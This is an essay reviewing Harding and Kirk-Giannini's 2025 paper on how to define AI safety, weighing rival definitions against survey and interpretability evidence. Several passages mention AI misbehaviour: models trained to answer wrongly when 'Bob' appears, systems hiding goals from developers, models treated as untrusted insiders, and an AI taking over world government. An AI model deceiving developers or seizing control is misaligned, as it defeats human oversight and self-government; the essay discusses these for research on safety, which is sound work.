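# Harding and Kirk-Giannini on what AI safety is and should be

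## The question, the proposed definition and its two rivals

AI safety is a research field concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of its researchers write theoretical papers on whether very capable machines would act in line with human interests. Others test how easily users can trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers, try to work out what happens inside neural networks, or draft rules for governments. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, centres on conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), and studies bias, accountability and the social effects of AI. People disagree about whether that work is also AI safety, and the field has no settled test for deciding.

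In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is large or small, happening now or decades away. By this definition, a study of racial bias in face recognition would belong as fully as a study of how a future system might escape human control.

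Harding and Kirk-Giannini both have ties to the side of the field that worries about extinction. In 2023 they were fellows at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. The center describes itself on its *About Us* page as a research and field-building nonprofit. Harding, a doctoral student at Stanford, is also an affiliate of the philosopher Seth Lazar's group, the MINT Lab. Lazar has criticised the side worried about extinction for its narrowness. The center's *Jacqueline Harding* profile mentions an interest in "grounding talk of future risks in concrete present harms". Kirk-Giannini teaches philosophy at Rutgers University–Newark and has written on existential catastrophe from AI and on social philosophy.

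A CV that Harding last updated in December 2023 lists a joint paper with Kirk-Giannini on the relationship between AI ethics and AI safety, then under review and probably an early version of the paper discussed here. Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the finished draft on social media on 13 January 2025, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published it on 24 June. It is the first of 22 articles in an issue on AI, volume 182, number 7, at pages 1495–1518, according to the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the journal's special issue on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page. The paper criticises Hendrycks's own definition of the field, among others.

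### Why the boundary matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their argument about what to call "AI safety" is only about a word. Sociologists of science have long observed that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and the standards by which they judge one another's papers. The boundaries also affect who counts as an expert, and so whom governments ask for advice. These effects get stronger as the boundaries become built into journals, conferences, departments and funding bodies. If a foundation has money for AI safety and its staff do not think of privacy as a safety topic, a privacy researcher will probably get none of it, however much harm the project would have prevented.

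By 2023 people were arguing about the boundary in public. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Not all the signatories meant the same thing by it. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, wrote within days of signing that AI did not threaten human extinction, and that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war had suggested "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Bender (2023) replied from AI ethics in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article for Scientific American. She named wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat, and called the wiping out of humanity imaginary. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*,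 accepted the extinction threat but held that work on current problems could help to prevent it.

The immediate background to the paper is two short articles from 14 July 2023. Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote one of them, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), for the journal *Science*. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda attracting this attention was inadequate, and wanted a *sociotechnical* one. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as one part of the wider social systems in which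 people use it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini published the other article in the *Boston Globe* under the title "AI's future worries us. So does AI's present." In the 2025 paper, they cite it, thank Lazar for detailed comments, and present their recommendations as continuing Lazar and Nelson's attempt to widen the field.

Some people think it is a mistake to widen the definition of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it absurd to use the same term for existential risk and the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures, and thought the confusion was deliberate. The worry is that if one term covers both, people will treat the smaller problem as more urgent than it is because they associate it with the larger one.

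### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition they call The Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so a project counts as AI safety research if it has that aim, and only then. Its method doesn't matter, nor does the size of the harm or whether the system that would cause it exists yet. Success doesn't matter either. A failed attempt to stop a model producing slurs would be AI safety research, but a discovery that happened to make models safer would not be if the researcher only wanted them to run faster.

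Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort the research that meets this test into three broad groups. The first is non-empirical work on harms, and a good example is the list of harms from generative AI that Laura Weidinger and colleagues drew up in 2023. It has seven headings:

- representational harms, such as bias against social groups
- toxicity, such as hateful content
- misinformation
- loss of privacy, when users can extract private information from training data
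- loss of autonomy, when people come to rely on models too much
- economic harms, when automation deepens existing inequality
- environmental harms, such as the energy that training consumes

Arguments that an advanced AI system would try to accumulate resources, whatever its final goals, fall into the same group.

The next kind of research aims to understand current systems. In *red-teaming*, testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to get a model to do what it should not. They begin with a "threat model", a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, chosen to match the conditions in which people will really use the system. The procedure is much the same whether the testers are trying to elicit hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

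The remaining group is research on preventing harm. It includes *scalable oversight*, which means finding ways to supervise a model that outperforms its supervisor. One proposal is debate. The model answers a question from the supervisor, then defends its answer against a second system, usually a copy of itself. A supervisor who can't judge the answer directly may still be able to judge which system won the debate, and that verdict serves as the training signal. Researchers can test such a method on tasks where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than a human expert. The supervisor tries to get good behaviour from the model, and the expert checks the result. Researchers hope that a method that passes this test will also work where no expert exists.

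A definition this wide invites the complaint that it lets in everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer with a list of research on the ethics of AI that it leaves out:

- Work on power and legitimacy, for example on who has the right to govern people by means of an algorithm. Such questions are not naturally questions about harm.
- Work on transparency for its own sake. Someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a loan may deserve to know why, even if the explanation will never make the algorithm better.
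- Work on accountability, so far as its purpose is justice for people whom AI has already harmed and not the prevention of further harm.
- Work on human flourishing, such as research into new forms of political representation that AI might make possible.

They add that AI safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has occurred. Work that questions either assumption will often fall outside the field. One project can also serve several purposes and so belong to several fields.

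The list keeps the definition from being trivial and shows that The Safety Conception would not cover all of AI ethics. Measuring bias in order to reduce it counts as AI safety, but asking what a person is owed after a biased decision counts only so far as the answer prevents further biased decisions. Many people at FAccT do both kinds of work, sometimes in one paper.

The definition does not settle what counts as a harm, and how sharply it separates AI safety from other work depends on that. The paper says that the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, yet it excludes much work on power. These verdicts are consistent if the included work is concerned with the damage that concentrated power does and the excluded work with the fact that nobody authorised it. But a philosopher who thinks that being subject to unauthorised power is already a harm would count most of the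 excluded work as AI safety.

### Manifest and operative concepts

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many AI safety researchers would agree with The Safety Conception. They cite an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which describes the field's concern as "unintended and harmful behavior" in AI systems, along with statements by a Washington think tank, by the US AI Safety Institute and on Wikipedia. *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's 2025 survey of approaches to safety, defines the field in nearly the same way. But two of the cited definitions are narrower than The Safety Conception. Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, so their description would not cover a terrorist's deliberate use of a chatbot, and the think tank's definition covers only research in machine learning, which leaves out most work on governance.

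Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to explain what there is to argue about if nearly everyone agrees. A group's *manifest* concept is the one its members think they are applying when they use a word, and their *operative* concept is the one that determines how they actually apply the word. Suppose the staff of a town library say they collect local history, but for thirty years they have bought books about the railway and turned down books about the mill. Their manifest concept is local history, but their operative concept is closer to railway history, and they may never have noticed the difference.

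Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that AI safety is in a similar position. They think the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept, but that in practice people use two narrower ideas. Their larger project is conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving our concepts rather than only describing them, so they want the operative concept to change. They first have to show that people do use the narrower ideas.

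### The Catastrophic Conception

On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems. These are very large harms, such as those caused by AI-enabled terrorism or war, or by autonomous AI. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, are the extreme case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this view is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and they rely mostly on quotations to support the claim that it persists.

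Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mainly on four of these. In a 2024 study of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues report that its practitioners are generally interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events". The same year, David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include several prominent AI researchers, used "The AI Safety Problem" to mean that sufficiently advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research in machine learning as research to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". And in 2020 Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, opened an introduction to the subject with "the key concern motivating technical AGI safety research" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which was that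 autonomous agents much more intelligent than humans might pursue goals that conflict with ours.

Hardly any of these writers say that AI safety is only about catastrophic risk. Ahmed and colleagues say "generally", and they are reporting what practitioners care about, not setting a rule for who belongs to the field. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of emphasis, and their "more beneficial" is if anything broader than preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take "long-tail" to mean roughly "catastrophic", but machine learning researchers also use it for inputs that are merely rare, such as an odd road sign that a self-driving car has never encountered. The Wikipedia article, which the paper quotes on both sides, defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". Dalrymple and colleagues come closest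 to an exclusive reading, because "the" problem suggests that there is just one, though they were naming a problem rather than setting the limits of a discipline.

The phrase "exclusively or primarily" joins two different views. If AI safety is *exclusively* about future catastrophe, a study of bias in hiring software isn't AI safety, and The Safety Conception is false. If it is *primarily* about future catastrophe, the same study can still be AI safety, though less central. Someone who holds this second view can accept The Safety Conception as written and still think that most of the effort should go to preventing future catastrophe, just as a doctor can think cancer research is the most important part of medicine and still count dermatology as medicine. Most of the quotations support only this weaker view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own summary is that such language "de-centers" bias,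 privacy and the rest. That seems right, and it is a complaint more about priorities than about what counts as AI safety.

Ngo's case is more awkward. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count Ngo as rejecting The Safety Conception because they read "AGI safety" as another name for the whole field. They point to a 2022 overview by Samuel Bowman, who uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably but grants that the first phrase is vague enough to have other readings. The plainer interpretation is that Ngo meant only the safety of AGI, which is one topic among several, and was not denying that the field includes the others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's fallback is that their argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, whatever its name. That protects their recommendation, but it doesn't make Ngo's sentence evidence about how people use the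 term "AI safety".

The paper's own distinction between manifest and operative concepts raises a further difficulty. Definitions and mission statements are how people describe their work, so they are evidence of the manifest concept. Finding the operative concept would require looking at how people sort particular cases, such as which papers a safety workshop turns away, which applicants a safety fund rejects, and whom a ministry leaves off the list. The quotations provide little evidence of that. Lazar and Nelson's report that companies put money into one kind of safety and took staff from another is closer to the kind of evidence that would support the claim. Some evidence counts against the claim, such as an analysis in Tech Policy Press that found that only a very small fraction of published AI safety papers deal explicitly with extinction.

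### The Engineering Conception

The other rival, the Engineering Conception, restricts the field's methods but not its subject. Safety engineers try to keep engineered systems from doing damage. They identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. On the Engineering Conception, work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies these methods to AI. A project can therefore belong to the field to some degree, whereas under The Safety Conception it either belongs or does not.

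Much technical work fits this definition. Testing whether a model still performs well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs is a way to estimate the reliability of a component. Studying how a system can earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted is a form of hazard identification. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research that the definition would exclude, even though it plainly aims to reduce harm: Nick Bostrom's theoretical arguments about the goals of intelligent agents, Joseph Carlsmith's attempt to quantify the risk from power-seeking AI, Iason Gabriel's philosophical work on what it means to align a machine with human values, and Yonadav Shavit's proposal for regulating models by the computing power used to train them.

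Their main evidence is the 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which is also the source of the seven kinds of harm. Weidinger and colleagues recommend an approach "inspired by a system safety approach from the discipline of safety engineering" and hope that it will bring together people who study ethical risks and those who study extreme ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take them to suggest that something counts as AI safety because it belongs to safety engineering.

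This evidence is thin. A field can be inspired by a discipline without requiring its members to use that discipline's methods, and the quoted passage doesn't exclude anyone. Weidinger and colleagues seem to want the same thing as Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a single field in which both communities work on the whole range of harms, and to think that safety engineering offers a practical way to get there. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that some authors claim only that the lessons of safety engineering should be applied to AI. It is therefore unclear how many people have held the Engineering Conception in the strong form that conflicts with The Safety Conception. The strong form can still be worth arguing against, since a field may drift into a view that none of its members would put in writing.

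What the Engineering Conception would count as AI safety also depends on which version of safety engineering it draws on. Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, write that system safety has for decades dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. If AI safety adopted that focus along with the methods, it would also exclude bias and loss of privacy. But Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the broad idea of safety in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, to conventional safety science. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it, the Engineering Conception restricts only the method. It would therefore include a hazard analysis of the stereotypes in an image generator but exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence. An exclusive Catastrophic Conception would include Bostrom's arguments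 and exclude the hazard analysis.

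## Which definition best explains what the field has in common

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many people in the field don't apply The Safety Conception in practice, so they can't defend it by pointing to how people use the term "AI safety". They ask instead which concept of AI safety would be best to have. This is conceptual engineering, and they take their description of it from the philosopher Herman Cappelen.

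One concept can be better than another because it explains more. As an early example of engineering a concept for this reason, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that mental states can extend beyond the brain. A concept can also be better because using it has better effects, and Haslanger calls the search for such concepts *ameliorative inquiry*. Feminist philosophers have used this method to seek accounts of gender and sexual orientation that would help to free people. Robin Dembroff splits the method into two steps, first working out which purposes the concept should ideally serve and then rebuilding it to serve them.

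Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two purposes for a concept of AI safety:

- (A) It should explain what makes the field's paradigmatic research programmes, the ones nearly everyone would count, parts of a single field.
- (B) It should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

A concept serves purpose (B) indirectly, because where a field's boundary is drawn affects funding and expert advice. The two purposes need separate arguments, because a concept could explain a field well and still lead to poor funding decisions.

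Purpose (A) also limits how far the engineering can go, since a definition too far from ordinary usage would change the subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept some surprising verdicts about which topics belong to AI safety, but they don't accept replacing the concept entirely. How surprising their verdicts are depends on what people now mean by the term. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that "AI Safety" has become shorthand for "AI x-safety", or safety from existential risk, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. If that is right, the wide definition goes beyond the shorthand but still fits some of the ways people use the term.

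### The argument from purpose (A)

The argument has five premises:

1. The aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI unites research as different as anomaly detection (spotting inputs that a system was not built to handle) and the theory of why intelligent agents might seek power.
2. The Catastrophic Conception arbitrarily excludes central technical work, which concerns present systems as much as future ones and has no deep conceptual connection to catastrophe.
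3. The Engineering Conception excludes central theoretical and governance work that doesn't use engineering methods.
4. Any other definition narrower than The Safety Conception would lose important continuities between research programmes.
5. Any broader definition would let in research that isn't aimed at reducing harm, and it would be hard to say what united the result.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that The Safety Conception serves purpose (A) best. Hardly anyone has answered this argument in print, so the objections below are hypothetical unless attributed to a critic.

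Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example of a continuity is that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely the text they learned from. Someone who studies only one of these outputs misses part of the explanation. They add that some feared catastrophes are larger versions of harms researchers already study. For example, researchers on social harms have long studied how AI distorts elections, and a larger version of that harm would be an AI-driven collapse of democracy that permanently disempowered citizens.

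The example shows that a line between small and large harms can separate problems that share a mechanism, but not that a field should be defined by mechanisms. Models also produce recipes and sonnets because of their training text, and nobody thinks those belong in AI safety. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, hate speech and bomb instructions belong in the field because both are harmful, and their common cause then gives the people who study them a reason to talk to each other. Some catastrophic risks also lack a familiar small version. For example, better filtering of hate speech probably won't help with a system that hides its goals from its developers.

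### Research on present systems

The charge against the Catastrophic Conception depends partly on what AI safety researchers do. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) provides relevant evidence, though it wasn't written to test Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They chose a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Even so, 72% of the 2,182 safety papers they found were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy systems. Tech Policy Press' *From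 Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a similar pattern in a separate review, in which roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk.

A definition that admitted only research *about* future catastrophe would leave out most of the field. But a defender of the Catastrophic Conception can define the field by its purpose instead of its topic. Researchers may study today's chatbots to prevent a disaster ten years from now, just as a virologist may study a harmless virus to prepare for a dangerous one.

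Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer this while discussing purpose (B). They say the defender must also assume that present and future systems are similar enough for lessons about the first to apply to the second. For instance, oversight methods that work on text-only models would have to work on other kinds of model, and findings about the *transformer*, the network design behind most language models, would have to hold for whatever replaces it. They say this assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others.

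Some researchers who focus on catastrophe state a related premise openly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. One of its background assumptions is "approximate continuity," which means that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress might still be very fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues assume that developers can keep testing their methods as systems improve, and so discover flawed assumptions along the way. This differs from the premise that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, which is that what works now will go on working. With continued testing, present experiments would be useful even if some of their results later failed to hold.

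Interpretability research provides some direct evidence on whether lessons carry over from one kind of model to another. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three techniques developed on transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that compress what they have read into a state of fixed size. Steering a model by adding a vector to its internal activity worked on the new designs, though often more weakly. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model, against 0.2 in a comparable transformer. Reading a model's developing prediction from its middle layers worked much as it does in transformers. The third technique, a simple probe of internal activity, could still recover the right answer from models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models were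 small, with at most about seven billion parameters.

A technique can transfer to other models even when the findings it produced do not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the two as separate open questions and notes that most of the research has covered just three families of models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the internal representations of different language models and reports a similarity score of 0.875 before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 after. It concludes that findings about how models process input should generalise across designs, while findings about late-stage reasoning probably won't. This is a problem for the defender, because someone worried about deception most needs to understand a model's reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list transfer beyond transformers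 among the field's open problems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are therefore right that the extra premise is uncertain, but a defender of the Catastrophic Conception may not need it to be true. The Safety Conception includes failed attempts to reduce harm. If the Catastrophic Conception does the same, a project counts as long as the researcher is trying to prevent a later catastrophe, even if its lessons turn out not to carry over. The definition would then exclude research on present systems only when the people doing it have no catastrophe in mind. This exclusion is much smaller than the premise suggests, though it is still odd.

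### Whose aim counts

The exclusion is odd because it can separate two papers with the same content. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as contributing to the safety of future systems. They raise this as an objection to the Catastrophic Conception, but it also applies to the Safety Conception.

Suppose two teams run the same experiments, find the circuit that a language model uses to recognise names, and write the same paper. One team wants to stop models leaking private information, and the other is curious about how networks represent language. If "aimed at" refers to the researchers' motives, the first paper is AI safety and the second isn't, though anyone trying to prevent leaks could use either. Motives also differ in real interpretability research. Barez and colleagues trace the field back to work on neural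 networks in the 1960s and 1980s that had nothing to do with AI safety, and say that many of today's studies are motivated by it.

The aim could instead be the one a paper states. That would be easier to check, but it would let authors move a paper into the field by adding a sentence to the introduction. It would also leave out much familiar safety research. Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 37% mentioned no harm in the abstract, while 78% of the AI ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups. Some of the missing harms may appear later in the papers, but a test based on stated aims could still fit the ethics literature better than the safety literature.

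A third possibility is that the aim belongs to a research programme as a whole. Purpose (A) is about programmes, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is about projects. Both papers on names would then belong to AI safety, because interpretability as a programme is partly an attempt to make models safer. This seems the most sensible reading, and it removes the oddity. But a defender of the Catastrophic Conception can use it too. If enough of the people who built and funded the programme were worried about catastrophe, then interpretability is aimed at preventing catastrophe, and a paper within it counts whatever its authors think. The comparison between the two conceptions then depends on the history of each programme, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't examine.

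Another difficulty is that researchers disagree about which programmes are paradigmatic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat anomaly detection as a clear case of AI safety, but Silva and Oduro put general work on robustness and uncertainty in a separate category called reliability, which would presumably include much of anomaly detection. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey names four approaches: giving systems ethical principles, scalable oversight, interpretability, and *corrigibility*, which means making sure that powerful systems don't resist shutdown or modification. Someone who started from those four could define the field as getting very capable systems to do what people want. That definition unites the four about as well as harm does, but it fits anomaly detection in a narrow medical scanner less well. The case for harm as the unifying idea therefore depends on having included such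 work from the start.

### Theory, governance and engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against the Engineering Conception is easier to accept. Whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to gather resources is a philosophical question, and a safety engineer's tools don't answer it. Shah and colleagues' practical approach lends some support. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well against honest mistakes, but they borrow from computer security to handle a model that might work against its developers, treating it as an untrusted insider.

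The premise is less secure for governance. Safety engineers have long worked with regulators. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli 2025) describes the *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, which began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. A proposal to require AI developers to submit a safety case to get a licence looks like ordinary safety engineering. Even the theory of power-seeking could count to a small extent, as an unusually abstract way of identifying a hazard. The Engineering Conception allows for degrees, so it would push this research to the edge of the field more than exclude it.

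### A narrower definition by kind of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two rival definitions and then generalise to every narrower one. Some other narrow definitions do seem to fail in the way they predict. For example, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and assigns deliberate attacks to a separate field. A model that gives dangerous chemical advice to a careless student would then have a safety problem, but the same model would have a security problem if it gave that advice to a poisoner, even though the same training text might be responsible in both cases.

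In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley and colleagues at York propose a more difficult rival definition. They argue that safe AI should mean AI without an unacceptable risk of physical or psychological harm. They place social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms under "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI. Their draft dates from January 2025 and does not discuss Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. It defines a property of systems, not a research field, but it naturally suggests defining AI safety as research that tries to prevent physical and psychological harm.

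This definition doesn't limit harms by their size, their timing or whether the system exists yet, so most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objections to the Catastrophic Conception don't apply to it. Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for not making it broader. The practical reason is that systemic harms such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy are indirect and slow, and depend on politics, culture and economics, so safety engineers can't identify them or estimate their likelihood with existing methods. The other is that a concept covering every bad outcome becomes vague and gives the discipline too much to do.

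Harding and Kirk-Giannini include psychological harm partly because the law already does. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also think existing methods can handle it, which they illustrate with a *bow-tie diagram*. An unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, goes in the middle. The left side shows its causes and measures to prevent it, such as more adversarial testing. The right side shows its consequences and measures to limit the damage, such as capping how much a user can interact with the system.

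Their narrower definition places both outputs in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example under safety, because hate speech can cause psychological harm and a bomb causes physical harm. The example therefore doesn't rule out every narrower definition.

The York definition does separate other related problems. A model that has learned a racial stereotype may insult a user and also rank job applicants unfairly. Fearnley and colleagues would call the insult a safety matter and the ranking an ethical one, though the model learned both from the same text. Silva and Oduro found a more telling example in several papers, which report that tools for filtering toxic language, and some alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. If safety researchers build a filter to spare users distress and it silences a group of speakers, the York definition puts the filter in one field and much of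 its side effect in another, even though the people responsible for the filter most need to know about the side effect.

The boundary between safety and ethics is also hard to maintain. Fearnley and colleagues say that people whom AI systems have wrongly accused of debt, or helped to put in prison, have probably suffered psychologically. Discrimination and poverty cause distress too, so many of the harms the paper assigns to ethics could also count as safety harms. Its practical reason for excluding some harms, that the methods for estimating them are poor, seems to apply to extinction as well. Extinction is physical harm, but its probability is at least as hard to estimate as the probability that AI will weaken a democracy.

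Habli (2024), a member of the York group, had earlier suggested a way to avoid this in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*. Habli wrote that AI safety "needs to be both expansive and specific", considering harms from social bias to physical accidents while also using the specialist methods that work for physical and psychological harm. Engineers would still know what their tools are good for, which is the advantage of the narrow definition, but the field would not be limited to problems those tools suit. On the evidence so far, The Safety Conception preserves more continuities than the York definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have not shown that it would be better than every possible narrower definition, and they give no way to weigh a lost continuity against a gain in precision.

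### Fairness

The Safety Conception also draws a boundary around the field, which causes the most trouble for research on fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on algorithmic bias clearly belongs to AI safety. But they also say that justice is a different goal from reducing harm, and that disputes over whether fairness can be measured bear on whether fairness research could "ever be seen through the lens of harm reduction". It is hard to see how this research can clearly belong to AI safety if its place there depends on an unsettled dispute.

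A hiring tool might wrongly reject 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. A researcher who lowers the rate for women to 10% has reduced harm, so the project is AI safety. Another researcher might close the gap by making the tool wrongly reject 30% of qualified men too. This succeeds by some statistical measures of fairness, but it makes some men worse off and no woman better off. The tool might also mark a woman down for her sex when an unbiased tool would have rejected her anyway. That is unfair to her, but it may not harm her on a common account of harm, which requires that a person end up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

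Harding and Kirk-Giannini could say that unfair treatment is itself a harm. All research on bias would then belong to AI safety, but so would much of the work on justice that they want to leave out. If they keep to the narrower account of harm, the first project belongs and research about the unfairness itself may not. They allow one project to belong to several fields, and *Safe AI and Moral AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly treats safety from undue harm as conceptually independent of whether an AI behaves morally. This position is coherent, but it puts some fairness research inside AI safety and some outside, even though the researchers use the same data and often the same mathematics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize narrower definitions for dividing research in just this way.

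### Power

Harding and Kirk-Giannini place concentrated power inside the field and legitimacy mostly outside it. This split holds only if unauthorised power isn't a harm in itself, which is harder to assume when the topic is catastrophe.

Many people who worry about existential risk would call it a catastrophe if a highly capable AI system took over the government of the world and people could never again govern themselves, even if it ruled well, nobody died, and people were healthier and richer than before. Dalrymple and colleagues name permanent disempowerment alongside extinction, and Fearnley and Habli observe that existential risks, as people now discuss them, include the erosion of human agency and autonomy as well as death. If losing self-government isn't a harm, one of the field's central fears is not a safety concern. If it is a harm, research on preventing this takeover is AI safety,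 and it is difficult to see why the field should exclude research on who may rightfully govern people by algorithm today, since that research concerns the same loss on a smaller scale.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably choose the first option, since the list of harms they take from Weidinger and colleagues already includes loss of autonomy. They could still exclude purely theoretical work on what makes authority legitimate, but that reply is weak because they count purely theoretical work on power-seeking machines as AI safety.

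These cases are also relevant to the claim that a broader definition would lack unity. Suppose we defined AI safety as research aimed at preventing harms *and wrongs* from AI, where a wrong is something like an unfair decision or an illegitimate use of power. This definition would cover everything The Safety Conception covers, without dividing fairness research in two. Its unity would come from the recognisable idea of protecting people from what AI should not do to them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say only that it is difficult to see how a broader collection could be unified, and they don't consider this definition.

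A better objection to it comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own warning about changing the subject. Food safety covers both bacteria that make someone ill in a day and lead that does its damage over decades, but underpaying farm workers is not a food safety problem, however wrong it is. The ordinary meaning of "safety" gives Harding and Kirk-Giannini a stronger reason to limit the definition to harm than the one about unity.

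## Which definition would reduce the most harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other purpose for a concept of AI safety, purpose (B), is to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. To find the concept that does this best, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three ways of organising the AI safety community, one for each definition:

- In the *Safe Scenario*, people rank research projects by how much harm from AI they expect each one to prevent or reduce. Governments consult experts to the extent that they know how to prevent or reduce such harm.
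- In the *Catastrophic Scenario*, the ranking counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and governments consult the people who know how to prevent that.
- In the *Engineering Scenario*, the ranking counts every kind of harm, but projects must use recognisable engineering methods and the experts must be engineers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to reduce the most harm because people in the other two scenarios give some projects lower priority before considering how much good they would do. In the Catastrophic Scenario, a privacy project gets lower priority however many people it would protect. In the Engineering Scenario, the same happens to theoretical work on autonomous AI agents, a danger that they think has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They conclude that any other way of setting priorities would probably be less effective than the Safe Scenario's.

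### Gatekeeping, assessment and safetywashing

Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the Catastrophic Scenario would keep useful people out, which they call gatekeeping. Research on today's systems would count only if someone argued that its lessons would carry over to future ones, and the researchers who made that argument would mostly be those who already accepted the Catastrophic Conception. They also think that people who know more about how societies use technology would probably have new ideas about every kind of risk, including catastrophe. They don't give a case where this has happened, so the benefit is a guess. But this does seem a poor way to select researchers, since you can't tell much about how well someone designs experiments from their beliefs about the future.

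Company policy already contains a filter of this kind. The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list which model abilities would trigger extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA is an exception, and refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks affect which tests people build, which in turn affect which research gets funded and published. In their count of conference papers, only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or society, and that share barely moved while the field grew more than thirtyfold. This result partly reflects their method, because they classified work on discrimination and privacy as ethics rather than safety from the start.

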